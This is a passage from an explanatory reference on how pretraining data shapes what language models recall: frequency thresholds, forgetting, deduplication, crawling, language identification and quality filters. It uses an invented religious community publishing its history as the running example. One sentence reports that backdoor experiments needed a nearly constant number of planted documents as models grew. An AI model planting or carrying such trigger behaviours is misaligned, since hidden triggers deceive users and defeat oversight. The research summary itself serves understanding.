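| Share of training tokens from biographies | Details recalled by the 70-million-parameter model |
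|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

These percentages are far larger than the one two-millionth of a corpus that a community might supply. But the 30% in the experiment covered more than a million people, so each biography made up only about one part in four million of the training text. Recall of a fact depends on how often that fact appears, and a community has far fewer facts to teach.

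When Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% but trained the small model for sixteen times as long, it still recalled almost nothing, even though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The longer training also included sixteen times as much web text, so the biographies were no more common relative to the rest of the data.

The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, meaning the amount of information its parameters can hold. As with packing a knapsack, the best result comes from filling that capacity with whatever is worth most for the space it takes up.

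Take one detail from one biography. If it makes up a fraction *f* of the training text, then using one more bit of capacity on it lowers the average loss by about *f*. The alternative is to spend that bit on web text, where it might help with grammar, common phrases or well-known facts. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* in the way that researchers have often measured:

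loss on web text = C + A / M^α

C, A and α are constants. C is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, and α determines how fast the rest shrinks. The benefit of one more bit is the slope of this curve:

benefit of one more bit spent on web text = α × A / M^(α+1)

In a small model this benefit is large, because plenty of common patterns remain to be learned. The model does best by spending everything on web text, however long it trains. As capacity grows, the benefit shrinks, and eventually it falls below *f*. From then on the biographies are the better buy. All of them are equally common and equally hard, so they become worth learning at the same moment, which produces the sudden jump. Setting the two benefits equal gives the threshold frequency, the share of training text that a fact must reach before a model of a given size learns it:

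f_thres ~ 1 / M^(α+1)

The sign ~ means "is proportional to", so the formula shows how the threshold changes with model size but not its value for any particular model.

This account assumes that training makes the best possible use of the model's capacity, but real training doesn't. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why small models miss rare facts: training on unrelated text keeps overwriting them. When they asked a model with 1.4 billion parameters for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements that its training data mentioned least, it got 17% right. They then added blocks of parameters that each learned only from documents on similar topics, and the score rose to 83%. The blocks also added capacity, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the training data contained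 enough information about these elements and that the original model didn't retain it.

### How the threshold changes with scale

To measure the threshold, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more common than others and looked for the frequency at which a model's accuracy fell below 80%. They repeated this for models of several sizes and found that the threshold was inversely proportional to M^1.152. The theory, with a separately measured α of 0.283, predicted an exponent of 1.283, which is a good match for such a simple theory.

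The next step is this reference's own extrapolation, which Gu and colleagues did not make. Assume that capacity grows in line with the number of parameters. A model ten times as large then has a threshold frequency about 14 times lower, because 10^1.152 ≈ 14. But frequency is a share of the corpus, and developers usually give larger models more text. The number of times that a fact has to appear is

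occurrences needed = threshold frequency × size of corpus

If the corpus also grows tenfold, the number changes by a factor of 10/14, or about 0.7. If it grows thirtyfold, the factor is 30/14, or about 2.1. For a fact that the smaller model learned after 100 occurrences, this gives:

| For a model ten times as large | Occurrences needed (measured exponent, 1.152) | Occurrences needed (predicted exponent, 1.283) |
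|---|---|---|
| Same corpus | 7 | 5 |
| Corpus ten times as large | 70 | 52 |
| Corpus thirty times as large | 211 | 156 |

So a community can't safely assume that the next, larger model will learn its facts more easily. If the developer has increased the training text by a much larger factor than the number of parameters, a website that was just enough for the old model may not be enough for the new one, even if the website hasn't changed.

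Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of corpus size. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data, randomly choosing how many copies of each to include, from none to 256. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and the larger model learned from fewer copies. With only 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

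Sixteen copies were enough here, while 3,000 were too few for Gu and colleagues, because Wei and colleagues' model had more than a hundred times as many parameters and was tested more easily, with the rest of the biography as a prompt. Each text's share of the corpus is more informative than the number of copies. The inserted texts averaged about 100 tokens, so sixteen copies of one made up roughly one part in 60 million of the corpus. In Gu and colleagues' long run, each biography made up about one part in 1.6 million, and the tiny model still failed to learn it. The larger model needed a share about forty times smaller, which is the direction that the formula predicts.

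The formula may not apply to everything a model can learn. In experiments on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as models and corpora grew together.

This result may also not apply precisely to a real tradition. Most of Gu and colleagues' models had 410 million parameters or fewer. They confirmed the jump in models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but with shorter training and only 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, and today's leading models are probably far larger. Their biographies were also all alike, while a community's website contains both simple dates and ideas that take pages to explain, each of which would have its own threshold. Averaged over many different facts, the jumps become a gradual rise. That may be why Kandpal and colleagues saw one, and why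 *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of 16 models, found that recall follows a smooth S-shaped curve as models get larger and topics more common.

Gu and colleagues tested three families of open models on real facts, using about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly as the formula predicts, though the rate differed between families. But the researchers could not count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used visits to Wikipedia pages instead. People may look up a film star every day whom few documents mention, or never look up a village that appears in thousands of lists. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.335 between page visits and how often each name appears in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia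 articles. Li's study found a stronger correlation, 0.774, between page visits and what models knew, but it used just 78 questions. The exponent of 1.152 from the invented biographies is therefore more trustworthy than any rate estimated from page visits, even though the biographies are less like real text.

### Getting more facts over the threshold

Gu and colleagues tried two ways of helping a model learn more from the same share of the corpus. The first was random subsampling, or discarding part of the collection at random. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept a random quarter of them, the model recalled about 24% of the details in the full set, which was nearly everything they had kept. When they kept 56%, it recalled about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, it again recalled almost nothing, because each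 biography appeared too rarely in the training data. With real biographies from Wikipedia, the model learned four times as many facts when half were removed.

The second was compact restatement. The researchers reduced each Wikipedia biography to a line giving the person's name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full biographies without increasing their combined share of the training data. Because the lines are short, many more of them fit in the same number of tokens. When the lines totaled 10% of the length of the original collection, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned twenty times as many. Such a large gain from a modest increase in frequency would make sense if many facts had been just below the threshold.

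A community can't copy the first method directly. The researchers controlled the mixing ratio, so when they removed half the biographies, they could fill the space with more copies of the other half. If the invented community deletes half its website, its share of the corpus halves, and the remaining facts appear no more often. It would do better to choose the facts that matter most and publish more statements of them. The rest of the collection can stay online, where it does no harm and human readers may want it.

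Compact restatement is easier to imitate because it only requires writing more short text. If the community picks 200 core facts and states each one 100 times, in sentences of about 25 tokens, the total is 500,000 tokens, a sixth of its existing collection. The figure of 100 is an illustration, close to the English cutoff for the OLMo model, and nobody knows the right number for Claude or GPT. At that scale, a few volunteers could manage the writing. Getting the statements into the corpus as separate documents is harder. Deduplication may remove sentences that are too similar, so the wording needs to vary, and a filter might reject a page of nothing but terse lines. Glossary entries, a festival calendar, answers to common questions and short introductions for schools would all give the community natural reasons to repeat the facts.

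The community's phrasing matters too. "The fast ends when the eldest woman lights the lamp" is clear within the community's own history, but it names neither the community nor the fast. A model that learned this sentence might not connect it with a question about either. Kandpal and colleagues' method would not count the page as a relevant document unless both names appeared elsewhere on it. It would be better for every sentence about how the fast ends to name both the community and the fast.

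*ShadowBench* (2026) indicates how much models rely on names. On little-known subjects from entertainment, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 17, when the questions described a subject without naming it. Models also have trouble with shared names. Li found that they recognised 45% of researchers with unusual names but only 23% of those with common ones, after adjusting for how often the researchers were cited. If the community shares its name with a town or a rock band, it should use a longer, unique form and spell it consistently.

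Even when a name is well known, models may not recall the other facts about it. Among the most prominent institutions and places in Li's test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, while very few say when it opened. Models were unusually good at the founding years of academic journals, perhaps because every reference to a journal article includes a date. The community could do something similar by giving the founder's dates whenever it mentions the founder, and by describing the lamp whenever it lists the fast.

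## Does repeating the same text help?

Copying one page to a hundred websites is far less work for a community than writing a hundred pages about the same fact. But identical copies seem to give a model little lasting advantage over reworded ones, and developers often remove duplicates before training starts.

### What happens after each exposure

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models, mixing the passages into the ordinary text.

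Forty of the passages appeared in training ten times each with identical wording, at intervals of 100 steps. (A step is one adjustment of a model's parameters, based here on about four million tokens.) Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Training then continued without any of the passages.

At each training step, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right ending of certain sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and the hardest required combining several statements. After each exposure to the passage, the probability rose for a few steps, then fell as the model trained on other text. It didn't fall all the way back, so the gains from repeated exposures added up.

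The researchers found that the loss after the last exposure roughly follows a logarithm:

share of the gain lost between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant, *a*, is larger when the model forgets faster. For a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, the constants were:

| Test sentence | Identical copies | Reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
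| Taken from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining several statements | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A constant of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of its total gain between step 10 and step 100, and another quarter between step 100 and step 1,000. Identical copies raised the probabilities more at first on all three kinds of sentence. But the model forgot them faster, and about a thousand steps after the last exposure the two groups had reached a similar level.

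The difference in forgetting is small, and it didn't appear in every model. At a later stage of training, the constant for reworded sentences was 0.21 in both groups. A model with 1 billion parameters sometimes forgot the reworded passages slightly faster than the identical ones. The two groups also contained different passages, which may explain some of the gap. Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, not whether the model would give the right answer. The experiment suggests that models do learn something from identical copies, but that the early advantage of identical copies over reworded ones doesn't last.

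### How far apart can exposures be?

If a model forgets everything about a fact before the fact appears again, the gains can't add up, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between appearances at which the gains can still add up. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves to the point where no gain would remain. For reworded test sentences, the estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model was between 72 billion and 295 billion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the type of copy.

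In Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, a fact repeated every 295 billion tokens would appear about 20 times, and one repeated every 72 billion would appear about 82 times. These counts would be minimums, since a model makes almost no progress in learning a fact at the threshold. They are not far from the cutoff of about 100 English documents that Liu and colleagues found for an OLMo model of the same size.

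The agreement may be luck, because the researchers followed the passages for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure and extended the curves to more than ten times that range. The threshold also depends on how the developer trains the model. It fell to around 3 billion tokens when the researchers used a sixteenth as much text per step.

Forgetting at this speed can't explain every failure either. In Gu and colleagues' longest run, the tiny model learned almost nothing, even though it was trained on each biography about once every 170 million tokens, far more often than these thresholds require. Either tiny models forget much faster, or their limited capacity also matters.

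### How developers find copies

To remove exact copies, a program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each document. Identical documents have identical codes, so the program keeps one and discards the rest. In the web data for Olmo 3, this step removed 67% of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. Many were copies of a page that the crawler had saved on different dates. A page that stays online unchanged for ten years therefore doesn't count once for each saved copy.

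A mirror, meaning a copy of a page on another website, often has a different header or footer, so its hash differs too. To find such near-copies, developers commonly use a method called MinHash. The version in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, breaks each document into every sequence of three consecutive words. Take these two sentences:

- The fast ends when the eldest woman lights the lamp.
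- The fast ends when the eldest woman lights the candle.

Each contains eight sequences ("the fast ends", "fast ends when" and so on). They share seven, and there are nine different ones in total. Their similarity is

sequences in both / sequences in either = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

The Somali project counts documents as copies if their similarity is 0.80 or higher, so these two fall just below the threshold. A mirror of a whole page would count as a copy. For example, a 500-word page has 498 three-word sequences. If the mirror adds a 20-word header, it has 518 sequences, including all of the original 498, so the similarity is 498/518, or 0.96.

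Comparing every pair of documents this way would take too long. The Somali corpus had about 1.08 million documents, or some 580 billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. In the example, the smallest number across both sentences is equally likely to come from any of the nine sequences. If it comes from one of the seven shared sequences, both sentences have the same smallest number. The chance of a match is therefore 7/9, the same as their similarity.

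The program repeats this with 64 hash functions and sorts the results into 16 groups of four. It fully compares two documents only if all four numbers match in at least one group. For two documents with similarity *s*:

chance of a full comparison = 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶

This is more than 99.9% at a similarity of 0.8 but only about 2.5% at 0.2. The method removed 113,896 documents, or almost 11% of the corpus.

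A text that has been thoroughly reworded no longer counts as a copy. For example, "When the oldest woman has lit the lamp, the fast is over" shares no three-word sequence with the original sentence. Light editing is less effective. If someone changed 18 scattered words on the 500-word page, the two versions would still count as copies.

Suppose the community's history is on five websites. If the extracted text is identical, the process used for Olmo 3 keeps one copy. If the versions differ slightly, the result is harder to predict, because Ettinger and colleagues split the corpus into 32 parts and looked for near-copies only within each part. Versions in different parts could all survive. If several are in the same part, the process keeps the one the crawler saved most recently, which might be an old mirror with a mistake that the community has since corrected on its own site.

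### Repeated passages

Some developers also look for repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, about 80 English words, but kept at least one copy of each. If ten articles quote the same long prayer, several of them may enter the training data without it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Tencent, found that keeping only one copy of each passage was too strict. In samples of repeated text examined for *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, passages with very many copies were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while those with only a few copies were more often quotations, reposts and ordinary paragraphs. Their method therefore keeps more copies of a passage if it is short or fairly rare. It keeps five copies of a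 256-character passage that appears ten times, but only one if the passage appears a thousand times. It also keeps only one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more. Models trained on the resulting data averaged 52.9 on eight tests, compared with 52.1 when the team kept one copy of every passage.

The method also replaces dates and other numbers with placeholders before it looks for matches. If the community reprints its festival calendar each year and changes only the dates, the method will treat the lines as repeats.

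### Copies as a sign of quality

People repost articles they like, so the number of copies can say something about a page. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested this by training models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from the same web corpus:

| Selection | Average score on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 |
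| Random documents, after removing all duplicates | 41.7 |
| One copy each of documents with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 |

Often-copied documents made better training data, but keeping all the copies made the model worse. The best selection, which scored 46.1, used one copy each of documents that ranked high on both number of copies and a separate quality score.

Developers treat repeated text in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues accept that the number of copies of a page is weak evidence of its quality, but they don't use it. Instead, they score each page with a program and repeat the best pages up to seven times. The program learned to recognize good pages mainly from chatbot conversations and answers on a question-and-answer forum, so a page that clearly answers common questions might score well.

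*FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus covering more than a thousand languages other than English, keeps one copy of each page and records how many there were. Its developers found that pages with no duplicates and pages with a huge number of them tended to be of lower quality. They therefore suggest repeating a page up to ten times if it had a moderate number of copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese collection, also gives more weight to pages with more copies, up to a limit. Salesforce's *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping separate counts of the crawls a page appears in and the websites that carry it.

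So in some corpora, a history that several other sites have reposted would get extra weight. But a community can't know which system a developer uses, and under the two that give copied text extra weight, hundreds of copies could get less weight than a handful.

### Why varied wording helps

As the tests on Wikipedia facts showed, a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, traced this partly to a lack of varied wording. Like Gu and colleagues later, they used biographies of invented people. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of them, and tested the models with questions about the other half.

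When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the text but answered almost none of the questions. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies in different wording, or when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

The researchers looked inside the models to find out why, and saw that a model trained on varied biographies of each person could retrieve the person's details from the name alone. A model trained on a single version had also tied each detail to the surrounding words, so a question that contained only the name didn't retrieve the detail.

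Real models can learn more easily from a single wording than these models could. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also improved a model's answers about people with only one biography. Web training data describes many people and places in many different wordings, which may be why even identical copies raised the probability of reworded sentences in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Variation still helps, but a community's data can be useful even if it states a fact in only one way.

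Including questions and answers in the training data also helped. When the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

More recent work uses AI to produce the variation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes teaching an existing model the contents of a small, specialised collection. Further training on the documents themselves was ineffective, so a model first writes a much larger and more varied collection based on them. A community could do this with its own three million tokens, though publishing AI-written paraphrases in bulk starts to look like manipulation.

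### When developers do the rewriting

A community may not have to produce the variation itself, because developers now routinely use models to rewrite web pages for pretraining. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimated that the ideal share of rewritten text for general web text grew from under 10% in their smallest training runs to 32% in the largest.

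A typical example is FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens from Hugging Face. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) describe making it by turning web pages into FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical word problems. If the community's page on the fast went through all four, a developer who used the results alongside the original would have five versions of the page instead of one, and its mistakes would be repeated too.

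But the rewriting model can drop facts. *AFCS* (2026) points out that the model normally selects which facts from the source to mention, and proposes choosing the facts first and having the model write a text around each one. Otherwise, the lighting of the lamp might appear in the FAQ but not in the table, and a word problem about the length of the fast would probably leave out the lamp.

Rewriting also makes text more uniform. When Niklaus and colleagues asked one model for 10,000 math word problems, 7,619 began with the same word. Models trained only on rewritten pages did worse than those also trained on original web text. The researchers attribute this partly to a loss of linguistic variety.

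None of these studies tested how rewriting affects a small community's vocabulary, but there is reason to worry. FinePhrase's developers used a rewriting model with 1.7 billion parameters because larger ones brought no benefit on their tests. Li's tests showed that models this small know little about obscure subjects, and they may replace an unfamiliar term with a common one. For example, a rewritten FAQ might contain the question "How does the group end its fasting period?" and the answer "A senior female member lights a lamp." This keeps the main fact but omits the names of the community and the fast, and changes "eldest" to "senior".

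That is another reason to repeat the names throughout a page. Explaining unusual terms where they appear would also make a rewriting model less likely to misstate them. How well this works in a small language is unknown. According to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which examines Portuguese, most studies of rewriting have used English.

### Many accounts or many copies

If twenty volunteers from the community each put the official history on a personal website, there would be twenty copies of the same text. One developer might reduce them to a single document, and another might repeat the text a few times.

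Each volunteer could instead write about the fast from experience. A cook might describe the meal afterwards, a convert might recall a first year of fasting, and a teacher might explain the lamp to children. These pages would share few three-word sequences, so deduplication would not remove them. If every page included the community's name and how the fast ends, a model would be trained on twenty different wordings of that fact, along with details that the official history leaves out.

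Independent accounts are harder to control. Volunteers make mistakes, and some will disagree with the official version or with each other. A short list of agreed names, dates and spellings would prevent basic errors without making the accounts sound alike.

Copies are still worth having as a backup. If a crawl misses the original site, the history may still get into a corpus through a mirror, and the text stays available if the original site closes. One or two mirrors are enough.

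## Does it matter where the text is published?

The invented community could publish its history on its own website, in a Wikipedia article, in a PDF or in a dataset on Hugging Face. The choice affects whether crawlers find the text, whether filters keep it and how many times a model trains on it. The developers who have documented their training data use far less than all available content, although Dolma-NLP's *Why Open-Source is the Lifeline for Low-Resourced Languages in the AI Era*, a post urging speakers of small languages to release their data, describes models as "ingesting any available content regardless of language".

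### Getting crawled

Common Crawl reaches only a minority of websites in any period of a few months. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared the domains in Common Crawl's archives for July to September 2026 with the number registered in several countries. The archives included 13% of German domains, 18% of Hungarian ones and 23–24% of Czech and Slovak ones. Many registered domains have no working website, so these percentages understate Common Crawl's coverage of working sites. In the paper's random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 responded, and at most 2,254 of those were in the archives. At least 70% of the responding sites were therefore missing, though some probably showed only a placeholder.

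A site that these crawls missed might still be in an older archive, and developers use those too. The crawler prioritises sites that are fewer links away from the rest of the web, so a link from a university department or a regional news site would probably help the community more than extra pages on its own site.

Some sites are missing because their owners exclude crawlers. A file called robots.txt, at the top level of a website, lists which crawlers may fetch its pages. Compliance is voluntary, as *terms.txt* (2026) points out, but Common Crawl complies. Lawenda found that the share of listed sites that opted out of AI training, either in this file or by similar means, ranged from 0.7% for German sites to 3.8% for Czech ones. So opting out is much rarer than not being crawled.

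Sites often opt out because of a platform's or hosting company's default setting rather than the owner's choice. Such defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, largely because of one platform for online shops, and 15–20% in the other three countries. When a company turned the opt-out on by default, 60–95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. The community can check its own site by adding "/robots.txt" to the web address and looking for the names CCBot (Common Crawl's crawler) and GPTBot (OpenAI's), or for the setting "ai-train=no".

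When a site starts blocking AI crawlers, older copies of its pages can also be dropped from training data. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model from Switzerland, describes identifying sites that now block AI crawlers and removing their pages from every crawl since 2013. Developers have little reason to make exceptions, since *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found no significant loss in general performance when models trained only on permitted pages. But if a community doesn't notice that its site blocks AI crawlers by default, everything it has published there could be removed.

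File format matters most for long texts. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, a Common Crawl Foundation study, Foppiano (2026) calculated how the crawler's size limit would affect 7.9 million PDFs from 2021. The current limit of five mebibytes would cut short only 6% of the files, but those files contain 30% of the text. A PDF normally keeps the index of its contents at the end, so a program may be unable to read even the part that the crawler saved. One common program extracted no text from 78% of the files cut at this limit, and another extracted none from 97%.

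Some developers download the complete files again, but this doesn't always work. FinePDFs, a large PDF corpus, recovered about 54% of its truncated files. Ordinary web pages almost never reach the limit, so the community would do better to publish its scriptures as web pages, perhaps one per chapter, and also offer the PDF for people who want to print it.

### Recognising the language

The developers of Olmo 3 kept a page only if a language-identification program gave it a score of at least 0.65 for English. This step removed only 2.4% of the original documents, but *FineWeb2* reports that about 60% of Common Crawl's documents fail the same test. Other filters had presumably already removed most of the pages in other languages. If the community published its scriptures side by side with their English translation, the page might score too low, and the translation would be removed along with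 the scriptures. Putting the translation on its own page would avoid this.

A program that builds a multilingual corpus has to identify the language of each page. *FineWeb2* uses the language identifier GlotLID, which distinguishes about 1,880 languages. If a page's language isn't one of them, the program discards the page or files it under another language.

Being on the list doesn't guarantee that a language will be identified correctly. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight identification programs on lines of web text that volunteers had labelled in 109 languages. They scored each program from 0 to 100 on a measure called F1, which falls both when the program misses text in a language and when it wrongly assigns other text to that language. For the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 93 on Bible translations but only 69 on web text. The Bible score is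 inflated because much of GlotLID's training data for small languages came from the Bible. The web score may also be too high, because the researchers used GlotLID and similar programs to find pages for the volunteers to label.

Language-identification errors do the most damage to small languages closely related to a large one. If a program mistakes even a tiny fraction of the larger language's pages for the smaller language, the mislabeled pages can outnumber the genuine ones. In *FineWeb2*, more than 90% of the pages in some small-language collections were initially in the wrong language. To clean these collections, the developers listed words common in each language but rare in others, and removed pages that contained none of them unless the web address included something like the language's name or code. A community could easily put the name of its language in its page addresses.

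A page that gets through can make up a large part of a model's training text in that language. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2*, 642 have no more than 100 documents. In one of these languages, two hundred recognised pages from the community could be most of the text. They would still be a tiny share of the whole corpus, so they would mainly affect how a model writes the language, and have less effect on whether it recalls how the fast ends.

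### Passing the quality filters

Much of the loss comes from simple rules unrelated to a page's subject. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed 40% of the original documents for being too short or too long. Rules on symbols removed another 22%, and rules on repetition within a page removed about 13%. A glossary with a separate page for each term might fail the length rule, but the same entries on one page would have a better chance of passing.

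Developers also use classifiers, programs that score each page for quality. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), many older classifiers, including one Google built for its PaLM model, were trained to give higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia and books. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a related warning that such filters can remove good writing in dialects.

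Developers have since changed what they count as quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes selecting web pages for midtraining partly with a classifier trained on another model's ratings. The classifier gives higher scores to academic topics and polished writing. The developers chose a filter that kept about 20% of the web text used in pretraining, while a stricter version would have kept 5.8%. An elder's transcribed memories might score badly, however accurate they are.

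Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics and rank each page only against others on the same topic, so a page about a religious fast doesn't compete with a physics tutorial. In their example, the rule discards the worst 40% of pages on a topic and uses the best 5% seven times each. About a third of the web pages that survived deduplication went into the training run.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that classifiers help mainly by discarding bad pages, and that the pages they keep don't closely resemble the examples of good writing. If so, the community doesn't need to imitate an encyclopedia. But the study also found that a classifier can respond to irrelevant features such as length. How current filters treat the writing of small religious groups is still unknown, so the old bias may remain.

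A text that passes one developer's filters may fail another's. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, started with 35 million Thai documents that had passed the filters for *FineWeb2* and kept 4.6 million. Some of the rest were duplicates of pages that the team had collected elsewhere. Strict filters can also benefit the pages that pass, because developers may repeat those pages to make up the volume. In one experiment, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept 10% of the Arabic text and repeated it ten times.

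### Does Wikipedia count for more?

People often say that Wikipedia has special weight in training. This was certainly true in 2020, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had trained on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over but on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. The figures for recent open models are more mixed:

| Training stage | Share of tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 pretraining | 0.09% |
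| OLMo 2 midtraining (three different mixes) | 3.6–7.1% |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3%, all of it questions and answers based on Wikipedia |

Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of pretraining data, mainly because it is small compared with the web. Olmo 3's pretraining mix included 68% of the available tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, compared with 55% of those from web pages, so Wikipedia had only a slight advantage.

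Wikipedia's advantage is much larger in midtraining. The smallest OLMo 2 mix included every Wikipedia article once, but only about 3% of the web text that had passed the strict quality filter, so a Wikipedia article was about thirty times as likely to be included as a web page that had passed the filter. In the two larger mixes, the ratio was between 15 and 20. Midtraining also comes late, so the model has less time left to forget what it learned.

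Even so, one article can't do very much. The developers repeated Wikipedia four times in the largest of the three mixes, so with the single pass in pretraining, a model would be trained on the community's article five times. An earlier OLMo model, similar in size to the smallest OLMo 2 models, seemed to need about a hundred documents for recall. Larger models can learn from fewer exposures. Other websites also copy or paraphrase Wikipedia, and much of its influence may come through them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how they weight Wikipedia today.

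The weights also depend on what developers test. *Organize the Web* (2025) adjusted the mix of web topics and formats to improve scores on two popular tests, and raised a model's average across nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6. Developers who choose weights this way have no incentive to favour pages about a small tradition unless the tests include questions about it.

The community also can't publish whatever it likes on Wikipedia. Articles need independent published sources, and the site discourages people from writing about groups they belong to. Members can still use an article's discussion page to point out errors and suggest better sources. But they need books, journal articles or news reports that outsiders can check, and a small community may not have many.

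### Do models learn to trust some sources?

Developers usually remove a page's web address before training, so a model trains on the community's history without information about which site it came from. Researchers have tested the effect of restoring the address or adding some other label.

In a 2024 sequel to their work on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a mix of useful and low-value text. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, each of which appeared 100 times. The rest came from biographies of so many other people that the model had little chance of learning any of them. The model stored about twenty times less information from the useful biographies than it did when trained on them alone. When each useful biography appeared 300 times, it stored only about three times less.

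The researchers then put the same label at the start of every useful biography, much as a real document might begin with "wikipedia.org". When each of these biographies appeared 100 times in training, the model stored about ten times as much as it had without the label. It learned to store more from documents with the label without being told what the label meant.

This is a very limited kind of trust. The people in both sets of biographies were invented, so neither set was more truthful. The useful biographies were worth storing because they appeared repeatedly. A label on a site that repeated the same falsehoods would presumably have the same effect.

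Studies using real web pages have also found benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's address did as well after 60 billion tokens as one trained without addresses did after 100 billion, on average across nine tests. Labels giving each page's topic or a quality score didn't noticeably speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, and the results suggest that addresses help mainly by showing the model which pages come from the same source. But adding a suitable address to a prompt, even an invented one, could change how the model behaved, so the words in an address may have some effect too.

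Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, because they were less able to infer the context when the label was missing. Questions to an assistant are often short. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* leaves out the addresses in the last part of training so that the model learns to work without them.

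It isn't known whether the largest companies use such labels. If they do, the community might benefit from keeping its texts together on one site for many years. This takes little effort and helps human readers, so it is reasonable even if they don't. The volunteers' independent accounts can stay on their own websites.

### When the main source is a bad one

Training data for many small languages comes from few sources. In 70% of the language and script combinations in *FineWeb2*, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. If the invented community isn't Christian, much of the text in its language may use words that Bible translators chose for prayer, sin or God. The rest may come from a Wikipedia edition that few native speakers have edited.

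MIT Technology Review described an extreme case in September 2025. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of its articles. Many had pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and later asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

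Bad articles in a small language can lead to more bad articles. Translation programs are trained on the little text available, including these articles. People then use the programs to write more articles, and the next versions are trained on those too. A developer in another country probably won't spot the nonsense, though a reader who knows the language will.

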